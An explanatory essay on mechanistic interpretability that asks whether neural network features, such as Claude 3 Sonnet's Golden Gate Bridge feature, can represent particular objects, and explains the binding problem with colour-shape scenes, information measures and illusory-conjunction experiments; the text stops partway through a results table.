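# Whether neural network features represent objects, and what binding adds

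## What features are and what it means to represent an object

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs come out right. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, researchers have to work out afterwards what the finished network computes along the way. Mechanistic interpretability (interpretability, for short) is the field that does this by looking inside the network. Researchers in this field usually describe what a network represents by listing *features*, such as one for the colour red, one for dogs and one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

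Such a list leaves open whether a feature can represent an object or only a characteristic that many objects share. People ordinarily describe the world as containing objects that are red and square, not just redness and squareness, and two such objects can be exactly alike and still be two. If a feature can represent only a characteristic, what else does a network need to represent one object as having several? Representing which characteristics belong to the same object is called *binding*, and neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers studied it long before language models existed.

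### Activation vectors and directions

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image into patches, and each token or patch occupies a position. At every layer, the network holds one list of numbers for each position, called the *activation vector*. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that this list has somewhere over 10,000 numbers in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The exact figure is proprietary.

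Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two kinds of component that do this. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately. So by the middle of the network, the activation vector at the word "square" can hold information about the word "red" that came before it.

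A single number in such a vector (roughly, a single neuron) sometimes tracks one recognisable thing. For example, researchers have found neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. But many neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that track only one thing seem to be rare in large language models.

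Interpretability researchers therefore mostly look for *directions*, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the activation vector. To measure how strongly a direction is present, they multiply the activation vector by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. In a made-up network whose vectors have only two entries, the direction for red might be (0.6, 0.8). If the activation vector is (3, 4), the measurement is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, so red is strongly present. A direction at right angles to this one, (−0.8, 0.6), gives 0 on the same vector. Neither entry alone is "the red neuron", but anyone who knows the direction can measure how strongly red is present.

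The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that a network has a direction for each thing it represents, that the measurement along that direction gives the strength, and that adding or subtracting the direction changes the network's behaviour accordingly. An early and often repeated example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that networks assign to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which directions are the best description of everything a network represents, from a weak version, on which they are the best description of some things. The evidence favours the weak version. Simple linear methods work for many concepts, but researchers have also found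 representations that spread over several interacting dimensions and that no single direction captures.

### More features than dimensions

A vector with two entries has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a vector with 10,000 entries has room for only 10,000. Networks appear to represent far more things than their vectors have entries. The proposed explanation, called the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network can use directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some crosstalk between them.

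Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a toy network five independent input features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all five were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When each was absent about 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

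In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one quantity is present at full strength, a measurement along either neighbouring direction reads about 0.31 even though the quantity assigned to that direction is absent. The two directions on the far side read about −0.81. A step in the network that sets negative numbers to zero removes the negative readings. The small positive ones are tolerable as long as few quantities are present at once, so the scheme is useful when each quantity is rare. It is much more useful in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

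It is less settled whether large language models work like this. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If a network does store many things as overlapping directions, a researcher who sees only the activation vectors has to recover the directions from them. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It rewrites each vector as

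x ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

The activation vector x is approximately a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of directions dᵢ. Each weight aᵢ is the strength of direction dᵢ in x, and only these weights change from one input to the next.

To get the strengths, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x for each direction, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalises the difference between the rewritten vector and the original, as well as the total of the strengths. The second penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a short list of active directions from a very long dictionary describes each vector. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every direction for every vector.

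In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token, and the rewritten vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. To find out what a direction might stand for, the researchers collected the passages on which it was most active. One direction was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other directions were active on brain science, tourist attractions or transit infrastructure. When the researchers strengthened the bridge direction, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

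### What can be decoded and what the network uses

Collecting passages and strengthening a direction are different kinds of test, and a good deal in later arguments hangs on keeping them apart.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activation vectors to predict some fact about the input, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. If the probe does well on new examples, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the network may not use it. The information might be left over from earlier processing and ignored by every later layer. The probe might also be detecting something that merely correlates with cats. A flexible enough probe can even learn meaningless labels, so careful studies also train one on random labels and report how much better the real probe does.

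A *causal intervention* changes the activation vector and observes the effect on the output. The researcher can erase a direction, strengthen it, or copy in the corresponding part of a vector from another input. Chalmers discusses an example that combines probing with intervention. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes that successfully decoded the state of the board from its activation vectors, including whether there was a black tile on the square e4. When they altered the vector to correspond to a white tile on e4, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. This is much stronger evidence than the probes' success alone that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves.

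Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine what each kind of evidence can show. Their main example is refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request. If the activation vectors at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. Nothing more follows, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the vectors and the refusal. If overwriting the vectors changes the refusal rate, a researcher can conclude that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Null results also need care, because if erasing a direction changes nothing, the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

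### Vehicle and content

So far "feature" has meant a direction inside the network, but researchers use the word less consistently. Templeton and colleagues write that networks represent "meaningful concepts – referred to as features" as directions, which makes the feature the thing represented. They then use the word for the thing that does the representing when they describe their autoencoder: "We refer to the units of this high-dimensional layer as 'features.'" The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects older examples of the same ambiguity. For instance, Elhage and colleagues write of "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", which is in the world, but they also say that curve detectors, which are parts of a network, "are a feature".

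Researchers have not since agreed on a definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input data and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". Philosophical usage complicates the term further, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) lists "features" among the ordinary synonyms for properties.

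Philosophers of mind usually distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. The lines on a map are vehicles, and the coastline is the content. In a network, a direction is a candidate vehicle, and redness, or the bridge, is a candidate content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge interpretability researchers to adopt these terms.

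From here on, "feature" means a unit or direction in the network that someone interprets as standing for something, and "property" means a characteristic of things outside the network. Redness, for example, is a property that a feature may stand for, but not itself a feature.

The distinction between vehicle and content matters because facts about one do not settle facts about the other. A single direction is a simple vehicle, but its content need not be simple. Chalmers notes that one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe, which is closer to a whole statement than to a single concept. Conversely, a network might represent one dog with a dozen directions at four positions, in which case a search for "the dog feature" would find nothing even though the network represented the dog. Even a complete catalogue of a network's directions would leave open what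 each one represents, and theories of content disagree about that.

### Properties, kinds and particulars

A feature might stand for a property, a kind of object, or a particular object. These are easy to confuse because English uses the same phrasing for all three, as in "the red feature", "the dog feature" and "the Golden Gate Bridge feature".

A *property* is something that can be true of a thing, such as being red. If two apples are both red, then on the view that properties are universals, one and the same redness is in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain the view.

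A *kind* is what a thing is an instance of, such as dog, horse or book. Many philosophers treat being a dog as one more property, which is harmless for many purposes, but grammar suggests a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of *sortals*, the technical name for kind terms, that words for kinds are typically count nouns, while words for other properties are typically adjectives. We can count the dogs in a room, but we can't clearly count the reds until someone specifies what kind of red thing to count.

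A *particular* is an individual thing, such as the dog asleep by the door. The term has no agreed definition, according to *Particulars* (Maurin, 2019), but two of the characteristics usually given are useful here. A particular cannot be in two places at once, whereas redness can. Two particulars can also be exactly alike and still be distinct. From here on, "object" means a particular in this sense, a thing that has properties and can be one of several of the same kind.

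Objects are a hard case for features because two objects can be exactly alike. A feature that stands for red should be active whenever anything red is present, and a feature that stands for dogs should be active whenever any dog is. A feature that stood for one particular dog would have to stand for that dog and not for a second dog that looked exactly the same. A fixed direction exists before either dog appears, so it is not obvious that it could make this distinction.

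The standard vocabulary of interpretability tends to hide the difficulty of explaining what it means to represent a particular object. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts, and give "a dog", "the colour red" and "words of praise" as examples. These are all general, and a particular dog encountered only once does not fit naturally among them.

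### Two scenes

A pair of very simple pictures brings the problem down to something one can test.

Scene A contains a red square and a blue circle.

Scene B contains a red circle and a blue square.

A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same list of properties as a scene with a blue square and a red circle. The scenes differ only in which colour goes with which shape, yet anyone who looks at them can tell them apart at once. A network that represents them correctly must have a different internal state for each, and that difference must reflect how the colours and shapes are paired.

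The same problem arises outside geometry. Chalmers imagines finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in an AI system. The system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and we could not tell which from a log of active concepts.

Three questions follow. The first is whether a feature represents something or only correlates with it. This is in doubt even for features that researchers have labeled confidently. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model flatters its user, and Chalmers remarks that this may reflect how the model is behaving at that moment, with no concept of flattery involved. The second is whether a feature that does represent something can represent an object, such as the red square in scene A, rather than a property such as redness or squareness. The third is, if features represent only properties and kinds, what else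 a network needs to represent scene A as containing one thing that is both red and square.

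## Whether a single feature can stand for an object

The case against features that stand for objects is short enough to write out in full. Call it the argument from generality:

1. To represent an object is to refer to a particular thing.
2. A feature responds to whatever has a certain property.
3. So a feature represents a property, never an object.

The argument from generality fits most of the features researchers have reported. A feature for red is active for both a red apple and a red car, and nobody thinks it stands for either. But Williams and colleagues list objects alongside properties, relations and whole propositions among the contents a vehicle could have. If the argument works, objects should not be on that list.

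Premise 1 is roughly right if "refer" includes reference by description. A detective who thinks "whoever broke this window is left-handed" is thinking about one person, even though she knows them only as the one who broke the window. Descriptions are made of properties, so a property that only one thing has might be enough to pick that thing out.

Premise 2 is ambiguous. If any characteristic counts as a property, then being the Golden Gate Bridge is a property, and a feature could respond only to that bridge. The premise excludes something only if it is about properties that exact duplicates share, such as being orange or having two towers. On that reading, any feature that is active for one thing would also be active for an exact duplicate of it.

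Even then, the conclusion does not follow directly, because premise 2 is about what a feature responds to and the conclusion is about what it represents. A smoke alarm responds to burnt toast as well as house fires, but we would still say it signals fires.

### Cells and features for one thing

The best biological challenge to premise 2 comes from neurons called *concept cells*. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. Each patient saw roughly a hundred pictures. One neuron in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Her face and her written name look nothing alike, so the neuron was not tracking a visual property.

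The Halle Berry neuron might still have responded to more than one person. A hundred pictures can show only a tiny fraction of the people who might set it off, and another neuron in the study, which fired for Jennifer Aniston, later also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A good Halle Berry impersonator would probably have set off the Halle Berry neuron too.

The best-known artificial counterpart is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic described it in 2024, along with features for the city of San Francisco and the scientist Rosalind Franklin that were active on images, names and descriptions in many languages. Templeton and colleagues reported that the bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. It activated more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions.

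Readers soon disagreed about how much those weaker activations matter. Templeton and colleagues had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about 1,000 activations of the feature by how well the text matched the proposed interpretation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by this measure the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post argues that naming the feature after its strongest examples is like naming water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that strength matters because deleting small activations damages the model's predictions less than deleting large ones, though it still does some damage.

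If feature directions overlap, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, crosstalk between them would produce some weak activations that mean nothing. So the weak activations are poor evidence that the feature stands for bridges or monuments in general. But they do show that the whole feature can't accurately be described as "active if and only if the Golden Gate Bridge comes up."

### A replica and a passing allusion

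Even if we consider only its strongest activations, the feature might stand for the bridge itself, for anything that fits a description such as "a large orange suspension bridge with two towers", or for a topic such as sightseeing in San Francisco.

One of the passages that activated the feature most strongly is about another structure, which people often compare to the Golden Gate Bridge because of its colouring. Another mentions the bridge only to say where a park is. If the feature stood for a topic, a passing mention of the bridge in a text about something else should activate it only weakly, so these passages count against the topic reading, at least for strong activations.

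The feature's activity on mentions of the bridge does not show that it stands for the bridge, because a mention of the bridge is also a use of its name. But the feature is also active on photographs, and Anthropic reports activity on mentions in Japanese and Greek, so it probably doesn't just detect an English phrase.

The description reading is harder to exclude. If another city built an exact replica of the bridge, a photograph of it that left out the surroundings could match a photograph of the original pixel for pixel. A trained network computes the same activations from the same input, so the feature would be equally active for both photographs. For single images, then, premise 2 is true even on its demanding reading.

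But the same is true of people. A tourist who saw the photograph of the replica would think "that's the Golden Gate Bridge" and would be wrong. Her thought would be a mistake only because it was about the original bridge, so we don't conclude that she can think only about bridge-like appearances. We therefore can't conclude anything about the feature from its response to the replica until we know whether that response would be a mistake too.

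### What fixes the content of a feature

A *theory of content* explains what makes a vehicle represent one thing and not another. It also has to explain *misrepresentation*, in which a vehicle represents something that is not there. Three families of theory are most relevant to features, and they lead to different conclusions about the replica.

On the simplest of the **informational theories**, a state represents whatever reliably causes it or varies with it. Interpretability researchers do something close to this when they collect the passages that activate a feature and look for what those passages have in common. The simplest theory can't account for mistakes. If photographs of the bridge and of its replica both activate the feature, then the feature represents "the bridge or its replica" and is right both times. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. His usual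 example was a horse thought caused by a cow on a dark night, which on the simplest theory is a correct thought about "a horse or a cow on a dark night".

Neuroscientists face a practical version of the same problem. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, notes that a picture of a natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the brain's primary visual cortex. From that fact alone, one could call the area a detector of scenes, of edges or of images on computer screens. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers usually vary the stimulus so that the candidate properties don't always occur together. They can also fit a statistical model with several candidate properties at once, to see which of them accounts for activity that the others don't. But Poldrack adds that the area may be responding to a correlated property that nobody put in the model.

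Fodor proposed a different remedy, in which a thought represents the cause that its other causes depend on. Cows on dark nights cause horse thoughts only because horses do, but horses would still cause them if cows never did, so the thoughts represent horses. Similarly, photographs of a replica would activate the bridge feature only because the network had learned from material about the original, which would still activate the feature if the replica never did. The feature could therefore represent the original, with its activation by the replica counting as an error.

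**Teleological theories** explain representation in terms of function. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but they exist because they pumped blood for earlier animals, so pumping is their function. A heart that stops pumping has failed at that function. Ruth Millikan and others extended this idea to representation. On their view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it malfunctions when it occurs without that thing. For a neural network, training plays the role of evolution. If training kept a direction because it tracked the bridge, then the direction is in error when it is active on a photograph of the replica.

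But it is unclear what training selected the bridge direction for. A language model's early training rewards it for predicting the next token. A direction that helps with this could have the function of tracking the bridge, or of tracking the kind of text in which words like "fog" and "toll" are likely to come next. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving speck raises a similar problem. Evolution favoured frogs that caught flies, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether the frog's visual state represents flies, food or specks. Sparse autoencoders add a further complication because their directions come from a second training process, so a direction in the dictionary need not match anything that the first network's training selected.

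**Structural-correspondence theories** explain what a vehicle represents by its relations to other vehicles. A map represents a city because the distances between its marks match the distances between places, and a mark stands for the station because of its position among the others. Poldrack describes several brain areas organised like this, such as the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. On this view, the bridge feature gets its content from its relations to other features, such as those for San Francisco, suspension bridges and fog. It fires wrongly when it marks the wrong place, like a pin on the wrong street.

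If the other city copied San Francisco's bay, hills and streets as well as its bridge, the map would fit both cities equally well, so something other than structure would have to make it a map of San Francisco.

So informational theories (once repaired) and teleological theories both allow a feature to represent one particular bridge, and structural theories could if supplemented. None of them makes it easy to tell whether an actual feature does. The next case shows that a plausible label can be far from correct.

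### A coffee feature that is active on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main steps of the Anthropic work on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with public weights. They used existing sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. Another language model had already labelled the features by reading passages that activated them. They then checked selected features by recording each one's activity on texts they had written, and by strengthening or suppressing it while the model continued a sentence.

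Their first example, a feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee words in German and Japanese. Its activity rose step by step across four groups of sentences that ranged from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

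Ronge and colleagues found that a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in the word "coffin". They gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who lowered something. Without intervention, the model wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the "coffee" feature, it wrote "casket" and similar words instead. A feature with a label about Morocco was likewise active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". The researchers conclude that these features refer to character sequences and not to coffee or Morocco.

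This is a practical case of the disjunction problem. Most texts that contain "coff" are presumably about coffee, so a labeller who sees only the passages that activate the feature most cannot tell whether it represents the drink or the letters. Fodor's remedy leads to a different result here than it did for the bridge. The feature seems to activate on both "coffee" and "coffin" because both contain "coff", so its response to "coffin" does not depend on its response to coffee. On that reading, the feature represents "coff", its activity on "coffin" is correct, and the label is wrong.

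The suppression test also matters because it shows that the feature affects which word the model writes. With the feature suppressed, the model still put the body in a box and only chose another word for it. If suppression had removed coffins from the story altogether, that would have suggested a feature for the object itself.

Another feature, labeled as being about wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a candidate feature for reasoning. It was active on vocabulary common in worked problems, such as "eggs" and "sharing", and also on the sentence "The new computer features a robust interface",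 which contains no reasoning.

The study by Ronge and colleagues shows that a feature can have a sensible label that fits its most active examples, change the output when someone suppresses it, and still not stand for what the label names. It does not show that most features are mislabelled. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say that they could not test a representative sample, and the coffee feature that worked as expected is as real as the one that did not. They also leave open whether a given failure lies in the feature, the label or the steering.

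Ronge and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus less on what features represent and more on predicting the effects of manipulating them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, which it calls behaviourist, and studies what features mean alongside the model's tendency to produce a singular or a plural verb. This approach is sensible for grammatical number, where the behaviour is easy to measure, but it is less obvious what behaviour would distinguish a feature for one bridge from a feature for everything just like it.

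### Whether a feature has its meaning alone

All of these tests examine one feature at a time, which would be a mistake if *holism* is true. Holism is the view that what a state or a word means depends on its relations to all or many of the others. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether the discovery of features refutes holism about the meanings that language models assign to words.

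The case for holism starts from word vectors. A model learns them from the contexts in which words appear, and words with similar meanings end up close together. Grindrod and colleagues argued in earlier work that a word's neighbours in the space are what matter, not its position, since two models can use quite different spaces and still give a word the same neighbours.

Features seem to offer a rival account, in which the vector for "king" combines features for masculine, royal and leader, each with its own meaning. Grindrod calls this the *feature composition view*. It can seem to follow from how sparse autoencoders work, since they rebuild activation vectors by adding features together.

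Grindrod answers with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be interchangeable, and you could rebuild many words from a common stock. Each strip is part of a printed word but not of the word's meaning. Similarly, a direction can be part of the activation vector without contributing part of what the vector means.

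That shows only that the feature composition view could be false. To see whether it is, Grindrod looks at the features active on the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*, using a small model where just four contribute noticeably. One is active on forms of "grow", one on words ending in "-ing", one on words that predict "me" or "myself", and one (on his reading of the examples) on verbs that apply to body parts. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but nearly all of its core meaning is in the first feature, which just means "grow", so the word has hardly been broken down. Features sampled at random from a larger model include ones for roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings. Sparsity can also produce odd divisions, such as a feature for women's names except "Lily".

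Grindrod concludes that features are not basic parts of word meanings. He says the method of producing them yields a flat list of separately labelled items, which suggests *atomism*, the view that each item has its meaning independently of the rest. But he thinks holism can accommodate them, because features also lie near other features with related meanings and so can join words as points in one large network of similarities.

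Grindrod's reply depends on the features being countable. A network of similarities needs separate points, but directions in a space are continuous, and between any two there is a third. He answers that the space contains more directions than meanings. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall lie close together, and we shouldn't expect another meaningful feature halfway between them. This argument rests more on intuition about meaning than on measurement, and he accepts that some meanings, such as that of "tall", seem to vary continuously.

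The evidence against the feature composition view is suggestive but thin, since it comes from one worked example and small samples of labels. The strip analogy is stronger because it doesn't depend on which features turn up. Even if Grindrod is right about similarity, we still can't use it to tell which features stand for objects. Helen Keller is near Jane Goodall in the space, and salt is presumably near pepper, so features for people and features for condiments are both near similar things.

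### Names and predicates

The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished names from predicates by how they combine, a difference that similarity doesn't capture. "Socrates" is a name, and "is wise" is a predicate with a gap that a name can fill. Filling it gives "Socrates is wise", which is true or false, whereas two names side by side make only a list. A predicate also has a negation, such as "is not wise", which applies to whatever is not wise, but a name like "Socrates" has none.

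Any name can be turned into a predicate that is true of one thing. "The Golden Gate Bridge" refers to a bridge, while "is the Golden Gate Bridge" is true only of that bridge. An ideal feature, active whenever the bridge is present or under discussion and only then, would fit the name and the predicate equally well. No list of activating examples could show whether the feature works as a name or a predicate, because the difference lies in what the network can do with the feature in combination with others.

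Steering experiments also don't settle whether the bridge feature stands for an object. When researchers strengthened the feature, Claude talked about the bridge, as if they had supplied a name. But Grindrod mentions that Claude also identified itself *as* the bridge, which looks more like applying a predicate to a different subject. The simplest explanation is that the intervention made bridge content available everywhere, and the rest of the network determined how that content was used.

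Experiments that vary a name's place in a sentence bear more directly on this question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a small language model on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder yielded at least one feature whose average activity differed sharply depending on whether that person was the giver or the recipient. So a feature can be specific to a name and also sensitive to the name's role. Such a feature might represent "Mary is the recipient", which is a small proposition rather than a name or a predicate. But it may just be preparing the model to write "Mary", because the activations come from the end of the sentence, where the recipient's name is the correct next word in the usual form of this task.

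A defender of object features can reply that this standard is too strict. On the *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke made prominent in the 1970s, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to it, and speakers don't need to know anything that singles it out. People saw the bridge, named it, photographed it and wrote about it, and some of what they produced ended up in Claude's training data. No such chain leads back to the replica. If a causal link is enough, the bridge feature refers to the original even though it would be just as active for the replica, and the argument from generality fails at its last step.

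The reply does explain how a feature could be about one of two indistinguishable things, which no list of shared properties could do. But causal chains lead from the feature back to many things, including the bridge, photographs of it and the letters of its name, and the coffee study shows that a feature can respond to the letters. A feature for red also has a causal history full of particular red things, and it doesn't name any of them. A causal link can settle *which* object something refers to once it works as a name. For a feature to work as a name, the network would have to be able to combine it with features for properties, so that "orange" goes with the Golden Gate Bridge and "grey" with the bridge next to it.

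## The binding problem

Suppose a network has one direction for each of the four properties in scenes A and B (red, blue, square and circle) and represents a scene by adding together the directions for all the properties present. It then represents both scenes in the same way:

Scene A: (red + square) + (blue + circle)

Scene B: (red + circle) + (blue + square)

The feature vectors for the two scenes have the same sum because the scenes contain the same features, only grouped differently. For example, let red be (3, 1), square (1, 2), blue (0, 4) and circle (2, 0). In scene A, the red square is (4, 3) and the blue circle is (2, 4), which add up to (6, 7). In scene B, the red circle is (5, 1) and the blue square is (1, 6), which also add up to (6, 7).

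If later layers receive only (6, 7), they will produce the same output whichever scene it came from. A more flexible probe couldn't distinguish the scenes either, because the sum no longer contains that information.

The argument assumes that all the features are added into one sum with equal strength. If red and square had strength 2 while blue and circle had strength 1, the matching strengths would reveal the pairing. Transformers also keep a separate activation vector for each position, so they need not put both objects into the same sum. Experiments are needed to determine whether they preserve the pairing. But a researcher who pools all the features active anywhere in an image into one list loses the pairing, even if the network kept it.

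### The superposition catastrophe

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) credits Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, with first pointing out a simple form of this problem in 1961. Neuroscientists studied it in the following decades because the brain seemed to have it too. Different groups of neurons respond to colour, orientation and motion, so a list of the active neurons would not show which colour belonged to which moving object.

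Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The correlation theory of brain function*, traced several difficulties in the brain theory of his day to its inability to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. The problem later became known as the *superposition catastrophe*, a phrase that Greff and colleagues attribute to his 1986 paper. They illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear. If a network has separate features for colour and shape, the features active for this pair could equally stand for a green apple and a red pear.

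The superposition catastrophe is a different problem from the one in the superposition hypothesis, despite the similar name. In the superposition hypothesis, crosstalk between overlapping directions makes it harder to tell which properties are present. In the superposition catastrophe, the directions can be perpendicular and every property easy to read off, but the information about which properties belong together is still missing. Giving the network more dimensions would eliminate the crosstalk but would not supply that information.

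### Counting what the property list leaves out

With more objects, a single property list fits many more scenes. If a scene has n objects, each with a different colour and a different shape, the first colour can go with any of the n shapes, the second with any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on. The list therefore fits n × (n − 1) × … × 1 scenes, written n!.

A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing among n! equally likely scenes takes log₂(n!) bits. With two colours and two shapes, there are 2 possible scenes, so the property list leaves out 1 bit. It leaves out about 2.6 bits with three of each (6 scenes) and about 12.3 bits with seven of each (5,040 scenes).

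*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this count, starting with two ways of describing a scene. The *property code* F is a list with a 1 for every property present and a 0 for every property absent. The *object code* O is a similar list with one entry for each possible combination of properties.

| | Property code F (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code O (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
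|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Scene B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the property code, since a scene that contains a red square must contain something red. The reverse is not true, as the table shows.

Now let Z be a network's internal representation of the scene, such as an activation vector. Huang and colleagues define *binding information* as the mutual information between O and Z:

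I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

H(O) is how uncertain someone is about the object code before looking at Z, in bits, and H(O|Z) is how uncertain they are afterwards. So binding information is how much Z reveals about which objects are present. If scenes A and B are equally likely and no others can occur, H(O) is 1 bit. A network that adds up its property directions has no binding information, because H(O|Z) is still 1 bit. A network with a different vector for each scene has 1 bit of binding information.

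This first definition has a weakness when the properties also vary. Suppose two more scenes can occur, one with only a red square and one with only a blue circle, and all four scenes are equally likely, so H(O) is now 2 bits. The summing network still can't distinguish A from B, but it can identify the two new scenes because they contain different properties. It therefore scores 1.5 bits out of 2 without pairing any properties.

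Huang and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which measures what Z reveals about the objects to someone who already knows all the properties:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The term I(F;Z) is the information Z carries about the properties alone. For the summing network, this is also 1.5 bits, so the conditional measure is 0, as it should be. A network that distinguishes all four scenes scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits. The score is only half a bit because the properties already determine the scene unless it is A or B, which happens half the time.

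In more crowded scenes, most of the information is about how properties are combined. For one experiment, Huang and colleagues made images of 18 objects each, with colours and shapes drawn from six of each. On their test images, H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0 bits, so knowing all the properties still left 32.9 bits undetermined. When they estimated how much of this remaining information vision models keep, they found far more in the full set of patch vectors than in the single vector that summarises the image.

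In defining the object code, Huang and colleagues assume that no two objects have exactly the same properties. (They call the mapping from objects to sets of properties "surjective", but they need it to be one-to-one.) Two identical red squares would share a single entry in the code, which would be 1 whether there was one square or two. Huang and colleagues suggest treating location as a further property, which separates the squares as long as they are in different places. So O lists combinations of properties, and it describes particular objects only when each combination has at most one instance.

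### When people combine the wrong properties

People sometimes match a property to the wrong object, as we would expect if they had only a list of properties. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers colours, shapes and other properties separately, and that attention, which they called the "glue", then joins them one object at a time. If people can't attend to each object in turn, they may join the properties wrongly. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (2012), a reprint of an article from 1982, Treisman and Schmidt give the example of a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase. An *illusory conjunction* would be seeing a green rose, a red vase or grey leaves.

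Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of Treisman and Schmidt's experiments in detail. Participants briefly saw a row of three coloured letters with black digits on either side. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on the letters, and then say whether a certain target was present, such as a red N. There were three kinds of display:

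| Display | Example when the target is a red N | Participants who said the target was present, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Target's colour and letter present, but not together | green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
| Only one of the target's properties present | green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

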